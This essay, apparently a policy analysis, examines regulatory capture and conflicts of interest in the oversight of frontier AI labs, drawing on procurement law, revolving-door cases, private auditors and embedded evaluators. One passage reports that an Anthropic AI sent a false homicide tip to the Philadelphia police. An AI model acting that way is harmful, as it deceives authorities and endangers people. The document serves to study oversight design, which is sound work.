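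They model capture as an agency starting to care about the firm's costs as well as the public's gains. The sulphur example shows why it is hard to limit the effects of a little sympathy. If 25 tons of sulphur are valued at $1 million, strict enforcement brings the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million, whether the firm had complied or evaded. An agency that weighs the firm's costs half as much as the public's gains has nothing to gain from being strict. An agency with any more sympathy than that stops making extra demands on a firm that complies, which is good, but it also loses its immediate reason to punish a firm that evades.

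With different numbers, one of these changes can come well before the other. Ayres and Braithwaite welcome what they call "efficient capture", in which sympathy moves both sides from hostility to cooperation. They want a professional culture in which colleagues think equally badly of an official who exploits a cooperative company and one who lets a cheating company go unpunished.

### Adding a third party

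Their other remedy, tripartism, gives a public interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In workplace safety, the group might be a trade union. A captured agency could then no longer protect a company on its own.

In the sulphur example, unpunished evasion saves a cooperating firm $1 million a round. If winning over the agency costs $400,000 in lobbying, the firm still profits. If it also has to win over two independent groups at the same price, the total cost rises to $1.2 million, which is more than the firm saves. Firms can capture these groups too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rivals to be able to compete for a group's seat.

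American nursing homes have had a limited version of this since the 1970s. State ombudsman programmes send people into the homes to speak up for residents, and by the early 2000s they had 927 paid staff and more than 13,000 volunteers. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) judged most of the programmes rather passive, but they repeatedly saw ombudsman staff turn up during inspections and considered this a significant check on capture. When inspectors found something that was bad for residents but not covered by the official standards, they would often call in the ombudsman.

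Campaigners might demand punishment whatever the company does. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding them encourages this, because a group that can't tell compliance from evasion does best by always demanding strictness. But they also report a study of 34 American states in which workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. The study measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

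Full information is the hardest part to apply to AI. A group that saw everything AISI sees would know details of unreleased models and working attacks. A government could admit only groups with security clearance, but then few rivals could compete for the seat, and officials would choose who watches them.

### Evans and embedded autonomy

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea promoted their computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He concluded that an effective state needs dense ties to companies, through which officials learn what is possible and negotiate plans. Without those ties, officials don't know enough to be useful. The state also needs a coherent civil service that recruits on merit and rewards long careers, because this gives officials autonomy. Officials who have close ties to companies but lack that autonomy end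 up serving particular firms.

South Korea came closest to having both close ties to business and an independent civil service. India's officials were capable but kept more distance from private business, while Brazil had some excellent agencies inside a civil service full of political appointees. Evans's extreme contrast was Mobutu's Zaire, where officials used the state to enrich themselves. Close ties were productive in South Korea partly because officials' careers depended on the civil service and not on any one firm. Its governments had also long tied their help to export results, which they could check without relying on companies' own claims.

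A testing institute has close ties to the labs almost by design, but autonomy is harder to build. If its scientists expect to spend two or three years there and then join a lab, their careers depend on the labs. Evans's cases are also limited as evidence, because the officials and companies he studied both wanted the industry to grow. The officials had to withdraw help from firms that failed, but they didn't have to stop a successful firm from selling its best product. Evans also found that companies need the state less as they grow, which gives officials less influence over them. He suggested that ties to other groups, such as workers, might make the arrangement last.

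### The nursing-home inspectors

If close contact makes officials sympathetic to an industry, they may enforce the rules less strictly. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) used data on Australian nursing-home inspectors to examine this. They compared the inspectors' attitudes with their earlier jobs in the industry, their hopes of future ones and how strictly they enforced the standards.

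Capture turned out to be three separate attitudes:

- Some inspectors identified with the industry.
- Some sympathised with the particular problems homes had in meeting the standards.
- Some did not believe in tough enforcement. This was more common among inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry.

Past jobs did not predict identification or sympathy, but hopes of a future industry job did. Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' past jobs and career hopes explained much about how toughly they enforced the standards. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait that officials bring from their old employer. They therefore thought it was a flawed policy to restrict regulators from hiring from the industry or officials from leaving for it.

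This is some of the best evidence that officials can be friendly with an industry and still do their job. One possible explanation is that the job gave inspectors little room to do favours. Braithwaite and colleagues report that different inspectors rated compliance very consistently, with reliability scores of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Tests of frontier models are newer and less settled, so a sympathetic tester has more room to interpret a result favourably. An AI lab is also a much larger organisation for a regulator to oppose than a nursing home.

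In the same study, tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time, so an agency can become more lenient even if no individual inspector does.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues apply the expertise argument to the way governments write AI law. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. A specific rule, such as one prescribing the exact procedure for testing a model, would be easier to enforce, but it could soon be out of date, and a lab could follow it fully and still miss the danger.

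Suppose a rule allowed a model's release if fewer than one in twenty standard attempts produced a working attack on hospital software. An official could check this in an afternoon. Under a broad duty of safety, the lab would instead have to explain why its filter is good enough, and the regulator would have to understand the explanation well enough to reject it if it is weak. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They still want close oversight by regulators and third parties, and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise, because they assume that labs' incentives differ from the public interest.

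Broad principles also give a captured official more discretion to abuse, but precise rules may protect against this less well than they seem to. Braithwaite and Braithwaite found in *The Politics of Legalism* that nursing-home inspectors did not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. Pursuing reliability in one part of the law could also make the law as a whole less reliable.

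Schuett and colleagues are arguing for close supervision. Their argument gives a regulator good reason to spend time with a lab's engineers and study its safety case in detail, but it doesn't give the regulator's government a reason to run a benefits helpline on the lab's model.

### What the company chooses to show

Defenders of closeness argue that people inside a company disagree, and that some of them will tell a regulator what the company wants hidden. This is their answer to the main objection, that a close regulator learns only what the company wants it to know. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, safety directors at coal mines and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside, say that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the problem and the files that proved it. Inspectors who arrived looking like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones learned enough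 to be tough later. Ayres and Braithwaite write that in the United States and Australia, staff gave inspectors a useful tip-off during almost every nursing-home inspection.

Unlike voluntary testers, these inspectors could order the repair, so a worried employee had a reason to talk to them. A lab engineer who tips off AISI takes a similar risk, but AISI can only advise. Under a voluntary agreement, the lab also controls what the testers see and whom they meet. Anderljung and colleagues listed whistleblower protection, disclosure and monitoring as ways for regulators to learn what happens inside the labs. With those protections and a statutory right of access, a regulator could learn more through friendly relations without relying on them alone.

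Close contact with a company does not help a regulator catch a danger that everyone involved has overlooked. In April 2011, part of the fuselage skin tore off a Southwest plane in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from the FAA, found no sign of wrongdoing or missed inspections. According to Reiss, the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA had all believed this part of the plane could not fail at that age, so nobody had checked it for cracks.

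## The view that conflict-of-interest rules are enough

The third view is that conflict-of-interest rules are enough, and that a government needn't split up its testing body or keep the labs at a distance. It can keep good relations with a lab and use rules to remove the opportunities for favours. For example, it can stop a scientist who writes papers with a lab from grading that lab's models, keep the ministry's buyers away from the testers, and make departing officials wait before they lobby former colleagues.

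In the worked example, the government could have dealt with much of the difficulty before anyone found the hospital flaw. Rules could have given staff outside the joint programme the final say on each test, barred the welfare ministry from contacting them about a pending result, and required them to report every serious flaw within five days. The partnership, the helpline contract and the power to delay a release would all have remained in place. These rules might cost a few extra salaries, whereas a separate regulator would have to duplicate much of an institute that took years to recruit its experts.

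Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab or might want to. A government that refuses to hire anyone with such ties will end up with less knowledgeable staff, and Makkai and Braithwaite's study of nursing-home inspectors suggests that it may gain little in return. Having separate agencies partner with labs and regulate them wouldn't remove the need for conflict-of-interest rules, because the regulator's staff will also have friends at labs, shares in them and job offers from them.

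### Three kinds of organisational conflict

American procurement law distinguishes three kinds of organisational conflict of interest, and all three can arise when a lab helps design safety tests and then sells the tested model to the government. Congress named them in a 2022 Act. According to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, the Act followed a public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time. The Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed detailed definitions in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

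**Biased ground rules** arise when a company working on one government contract influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. Suppose one lab helped to write the institute's safety test, and the welfare ministry will only buy a model that blocks 90 per cent of the attacks in it. The test contains 150 attacks made in a single message and 50 spread over a long conversation.

| | Single-message attacks blocked | Long-conversation attacks blocked | Score on this test | Score with 100 attacks of each kind |
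| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab that helped write the test | 98% | 70% | 91% | 84% |
| Rival lab | 88% | 92% | 89% | 90% |

The lab passes and its rival fails, but an equal mix of attacks would reverse the result. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers tend to think of the attacks they have already learned to stop. The three agencies worried that a company could skew a competition "whether intentionally or not".

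**Unequal access to information** arises when a company has information from the government that other bidders lack and that may help it win. Through joint research, a lab might learn which tests the institute is planning, how rival models failed or what the ministry is willing to pay. The lab's knowledge of its own model doesn't count, and neither does ordinary experience from earlier government work, which the agencies call a "natural advantage".

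**Impaired objectivity** arises when a company has interests that may stop it from giving the government impartial advice. For example, if the institute asks a lab's engineer whether seven successful attacks in twenty point to a deep flaw or a weak filter, the engineer's employer stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the answer.

The agencies wrote these definitions for contractors, which leaves gaps when a government applies them to AI testing. A lab that helps design a test under an unpaid research agreement is not performing a government contract, so it may fall outside the definition of biased ground rules. The proposal also exempts purchases of commercial products, which might include an off-the-shelf model. All three definitions concern the company's position, so they don't cover a government scientist who hesitates to fail a partner's model.

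A great strength of procurement rules is that losing bidders have a reason to enforce them. A company that loses a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims, and much of the guidance on conflicts comes from such protests, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. A rival lab that lost the helpline contract would have the lawyers and the motive to protest. Safety testing has no equivalent check. If the institute is too lenient with one lab, the others may welcome it because their own models will be tested next, and the hospital's patients will never hear about the decision.

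### The unfinished American rewrite

The existing American rules are in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the federal government's purchasing rulebook. The Pentagon buys weapons under them, and they have barely changed since the 1960s, according to Steptoe. The agencies proposed an update in 2011 and withdrew it ten years later. The 2022 Act required them to try again, and they issued a new proposal in January 2025, months late.

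Three months after that, President Trump ordered that the whole FAR be simplified. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, told GSA's buyers to use a rewritten Part 9 from November 2025, which keeps the old conflict rules with plain-language edits. The agencies had planned to put the new rules in Part 3. But the Department of Commerce (2025), which houses the American testing body, told its contracting officers that the rewritten Part 3 doesn't implement them and that "subsequent policy" would address them.

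The FAR Council is now making these interim texts permanent. It proposed 20 parts in June 2026 and another 16, including Part 9, in September, with a final set still to come, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). A commentary in the National Law Review describes the proposal for Part 3 as a move towards flexible, risk-based standards on ethics and conflicts. GSA's buyers are still using a plainer version of the old rules, nearly four years after Congress asked for modern ones.

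### What each tool is for

The usual tools deal with different failures:

| Tool | Failure it targets | Possible use with an AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance | A conflict arising in the first place | Several labs and a university advise on a test, so that no single lab shapes it |
| Limit on future contracts | A company shaping a purchase it hopes to win | A lab that helps write the helpline's safety test can't bid for the helpline for two years |
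| Firewall | Inside information reaching people who could exploit it | Lab staff who see unpublished tests can't train models or prepare bids |
| Recusal | People deciding cases in which they have an interest | A scientist who writes papers with a lab doesn't grade its models |
| Disclosure | Hidden interests and buried results | The institute publishes its staff's ties to labs and, after a fixed delay, its test results |
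| Cooling-off period | Officials doing favours in the hope of a job, or selling their contacts afterwards | A former head of testing can't lobby for a lab for two years |

A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another. A firewall can keep unpublished tests from a lab's sales team, but it can't correct a test that already favours the lab's model. To avoid impaired objectivity, the Federal Register proposal suggests taking advice from more than one contractor, or writing the contract so that the work needs no subjective judgement. The second option is hard to use with frontier models because much of the work is judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

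The proposal also lets officials proceed despite a conflict. A contracting officer could accept the risk of impaired objectivity if it is manageable and the expected benefits outweigh it, and an agency head could waive the rules in some circumstances. This is sensible when only one company can do an urgent job. But in the helpline case, it would leave the decision to the ministry that most wants the model.

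Disclosure is the best answer to an objection that arises from Laffont and Tirole's model. Rules against gifts and job offers don't affect L, the loss that an agency suffers when a bad result damages its partnership with the lab. But if the agency has to publish its results, hiding one becomes an offence. Let P be the penalty and p the chance that someone discovers the breach. The condition for honest reporting is then

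R ≥ S ÷ (1 + λ) + L − p × P

With a partnership and strict rules on favours, the agency needed a reward of $15 million to report the flaw. A disclosure rule can reduce that amount by penalising officials who are caught hiding the flaw. If they dread the penalty as much as a loss of $50 million, and the chance of discovery is one in five, the necessary reward falls to $5 million. But if only the institute and the lab know about the result, discovery is very unlikely and the rule achieves very little. A disclosure rule therefore needs whistleblowers, auditors or a second team with access to the same model.

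### The clause in the Google DeepMind agreement

In its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the UK government commits to following procurement law. Both parties agree that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition, and state that there is "no intent" to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest "in relation to any future procurements".

A company can skew a competition without meaning to, so good intentions are a weak safeguard. Under the same memorandum, Google DeepMind may lend engineering expertise to departments and will try to build a version of Gemini that meets the government's expectations for safety in education. An engineer who spends six months with education officials will learn what they want from a product like this and may influence what they ask for. That isn't necessarily unfair, and a rival that lost a contract could remind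 ministers of their promise of equal treatment. But the memorandum is non-binding and has no firewall, no recusal rule and no limit on future bids.

The clause also covers only procurement, not AISI's judgement of Google DeepMind's models or any advice the company gives on future AI law. The omission is understandable while AISI has no regulatory powers. But the agreement lasts until about December 2028, so Google DeepMind could still be AISI's research partner if Parliament debates whether to give AISI powers over the company.

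Procurement law still binds the government in all three cases, but the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda contain no such promise of neutrality. The Anthropic agreement also covers best practices for using advanced AI in the public sector, according to a summary in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025). A company that hopes to sell to public bodies would then help shape the standards those bodies apply when they buy.

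### Rishi Sunak's conditions

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers on the jobs they took after leaving office. In September 2025 it considered a paid, part-time post for Rishi Sunak as a senior adviser to Anthropic. As prime minister, Sunak had founded AISI and led the effort to hold the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

The committee did not think the job could reasonably look like a reward. Sunak had taken no decisions specific to Anthropic and had met the company only at a roundtable and perhaps at large events. His inside knowledge was 14 months old, and the government had changed. The committee worried more about influence, because Anthropic had a strong interest in British policy at a time of intense debate over how to regulate AI. It set these conditions:

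- Sunak must not use privileged information from his time in office. This has no time limit.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help the company, or initiate any dealings with the government on its behalf.
- For the same two years, he must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts that relate to the government's work.
- For the same two years, he must limit his advice to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflict with his time as prime minister.

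Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the government, and Sunak said he would give his pay to charity. The conditions fit the risks well, but the time-limited ones had only about ten months left when the committee wrote, because the two years ran from Sunak's last day in office. They ended around July 2026. As an MP, Sunak was also subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

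A two-year wait also does little to weaken the signal that De Chiara and Schwarz describe. Serving officials can still see that a lab hires people from government, just as officials at a drug regulator can see colleagues leave for drug companies.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford's case tested recusal, because he planned to work for Anthropic and a public body at the same time. He had written the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI. Since 2022 he had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, including Britain's (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*).

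Officials had known of the plan since 31 July, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, Chris McDonald (McDonald, 2026). The officials assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed, with the approval of the department's top civil servant, that Clifford could stay. He would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would keep the company from profiting from what he learned at ARIA. Anthropic also said the two roles would not conflict (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

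Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter of 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), put four questions to the government:

- How had it made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment had it made before agreeing that Clifford could keep the chair?
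- What would prevent the sharing, deliberate or not, of commercially valuable information from ARIA's work?
- Could a conflict ever be too serious for recusal, so that the person had to change roles?

Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Onwurah thought resigning was the right decision but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

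In his reply of 18 September, McDonald said Clifford would stay until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the department began looking for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. Clifford had to stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. McDonald also asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. He explained the procedure behind the August decision but not the reasoning, and did not answer Onwurah's fourth question.

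Recusal was a poor fit for this job because much of ARIA's research involves AI. A chair who left the room whenever Anthropic might benefit would miss much of the work, yet the department wanted Clifford to carry out his full responsibilities. Recusal also can't make people forget what they know. Tom Darling, a campaigner, pointed out in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that ARIA's chair sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four startups in 2026. Darling wants a statutory cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to the companies it affects. The government has already abolished the committee that set Sunak's conditions and replaced it with a new system.

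The officials who applied the conflict rules approved the arrangement, and it took publicity to undo it. Defenders of the rules can reply that the case still ended well, since officials knew about the job a month before it became public and a resignation came within days of an MP's questions. But a little-known scientist with a job offer from a lab would be unlikely to attract a letter from a committee chair.

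ARIA funds research and does not regulate anyone, so its chair could at least hand a decision to a colleague. A testing institute cannot do this when the whole organisation has the conflict. AISI works with all three leading labs, and if it had to stop judging its partners, the government would need a second body able to test their models.

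## The view that oversight should sit outside government

Supporters of the fourth view would put that second body outside ministers' control. They think separation and conflict rules share a weakness, because the government still appoints the regulator's head, sets its budget and writes its rules. In the worked example, even a separate regulator would answer to a cabinet that had already budgeted for the cheaper helpline.

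### The case against the state as overseer

A government that wants the technology may regulate it too leniently, as critics said the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors. It may also use a safety power for other purposes, such as negotiating a lower price, getting early access for its intelligence agencies, or punishing a company whose chief executive criticised the president. Stronger statutory powers make this second danger worse, which is a problem for supporters of the other views, many of whom want the regulator to have more power.

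Secrecy adds to critics' suspicion. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework behind a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier AI (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A government that privately learns that a model can break into hospital networks may prefer to keep that ability for its own spies. The White House's influence over CAISSI gives critics another reason to want testers who don't work for the president.

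In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that officials tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, but worries at least as much about other interest groups. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may lose business to AI. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby for protective rules, such as requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes openly.

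Ball also has practical objections. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Ball doubts that anyone can oversee advanced AI without using it. Congress may underfund an agency even when both parties support its mission, as it has done with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Labs may also tell a neutral private body things they would hide from a regulator that could use the information against them. Ball doesn't count recruitment as a special weakness of government, because by most accounts the British and American institutes hired able staff.

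### Licensed private regulators

Ball's proposal keeps the government involved, but one step further from the labs:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A lab chooses one of them, or none. The private regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the lab against them once a year.
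3. A certified lab gets a "safe harbour", which means that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model can't sue it for damages. The protection doesn't apply if the lab was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private regulator can withdraw this protection from a lab that breaks its standards.
5. The commission audits the private regulators and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. Every lab that relied on that regulator then loses its protection.

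The safe harbour is the main reason for a lab to join, but it limits victims' ability to sue. If a criminal used a certified lab's model to attack a hospital, the hospital usually couldn't sue the lab. Ball compares this to the telephone network, where victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company.

The last step is meant to stop labs from all choosing the most lenient regulator. Its success depends on how often the commission revokes licences. Suppose the safe harbour is worth $200 million a year to a lab, and a strict regulator costs the lab $40 million a year more than a lenient one. If the lab would lose the safe harbour for one year, the strict regulator is worth choosing only if it cuts the yearly risk of that loss by more than 20 percentage points. If the loss would last four years, the threshold falls to 5 points. A commission that acts only after a disaster might not create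 even a 5% yearly risk.

Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. That leaves the commission in much the same position as the broadcasting regulator in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, whose only sanction was too severe to use.

The proposal doesn't remove politics either. The commission's members might include the director of NIST, the president's science adviser, and people appointed by the president and Congress. A president who wanted to go easy on a lab or take revenge on one could work through them, although Ball would give the commission no broad power to make rules. Ball also expects some of the private regulators' staff to come from the labs and perhaps to have a financial stake in them. The suggested remedies are conflict-of-interest rules that would make staff sell their shares, keep recent lab employees off the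 boards, and cap the proportion of staff from the industry.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under the proposal, labs would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis's proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

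FINRA is private, but its power comes from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it, so they can't resign to escape an unwelcome ruling. A voluntary body for AI would have no such power over its members, at least until the second stage.

Nguyen and colleagues think a body of this kind could work, but they say the proposal leaves open basic questions, including how to fund it, whether labs could refuse it access and which findings to classify. Their main worry about industry funding comes from the example of credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid these agencies for ratings, which damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's safeguard is a board with more public members than industry members, but critics worry that the public members can also develop conflicts of interest over time.

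### The White House Accord

The White House chose a looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive all the reports. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, "almost a constitution".

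The deadlines were announced in December. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for their own standards. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

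The signatories also did not define who counts as an independent auditor or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and get a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would gain from formal standards, but these omissions are still a problem.

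The administration hasn't left everything to the companies. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, Trump's AI task force told companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). If a president can make such demands, self-regulation is less independent of the state than its supporters might hope.

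### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026 it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and sets the condition that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That condition doesn't cover every commercial tie, such as the joint business group that Accenture and Anthropic announced in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's corporate clients.

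METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR relies mainly on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

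OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Who may publish | Who may redact |
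| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's private regulators | Open; possibly donors or the labs | A public commission licenses them; each lab chooses one | They publish their standards; Ball sets no rule for audit findings | No rule |
| Hassabis's standards body | The industry, if it follows FINRA | Open; FINRA's board has a public majority | Open | Open, including what to classify |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | The company | No public report required; findings go to a board committee | No rule, so the company can negotiate it |
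| METR at Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic chose METR | METR, with no veto | Anthropic, for some sensitive findings |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Varies; METR relies on donors | OpenAI chose all four | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for delays | OpenAI, for confidential information |

METR's access has already produced a finding that the public would not otherwise have had. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In November METR published its own assessment that Anthropic's models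 were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers had to trust METR's conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. This is the cultural capture that Kwak described, and moving oversight out of government doesn't reduce it.

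### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay a private auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state pollution board.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial of a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to new rules:

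- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers took new readings at a random sample of the audited plants to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

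The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so skill or character alone can't explain the difference.

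The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

An auditor hired by the plant has a large L in the condition for honest reporting, because an unfavorable report may lose it the next contract. Random assignment and central payment removed most of that loss, and the repeat readings raised p, the chance of discovery. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

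The Gujarat trial is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. First, an engineer can remeasure smoke and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model is safe. Second, the private auditors were backed by a pollution board that could close a plant. The trial therefore supports paying private auditors independently of the companies they audit, but it doesn't show that they can replace a regulator.

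### Boeing's own certifiers

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company employs the people who check its work. The FAA, the US air safety regulator, has long delegated part of its certification work to aircraft manufacturers, partly because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers.

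The MAX's new MCAS software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew of important problems and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure.

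Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of such units and give them its own safety advisers. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and they face civil penalties if their managers interfere with the units' work. The act also limits the FAA's ability to delegate certification of new or unusual features until it has reviewed them.

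But the certifiers stayed on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions.

Supporters of private governance can fairly object that Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, while METR's staff don't depend on Anthropic for their salaries. The Boeing case is stronger evidence against the accord, because under it the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor will want to keep the client.

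### Taking the choice away from the company

Outside bodies therefore have the same conflict of interest as the government unless someone other than the company controls who pays and appoints them. Company funding doesn't always compromise an evaluation, as Huawei's British test centre suggests, but it is much safer when the company can't choose the evaluator or stop paying after a bad result.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the funding by task. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the labs would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Labs would also commit funding and access together for several years, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

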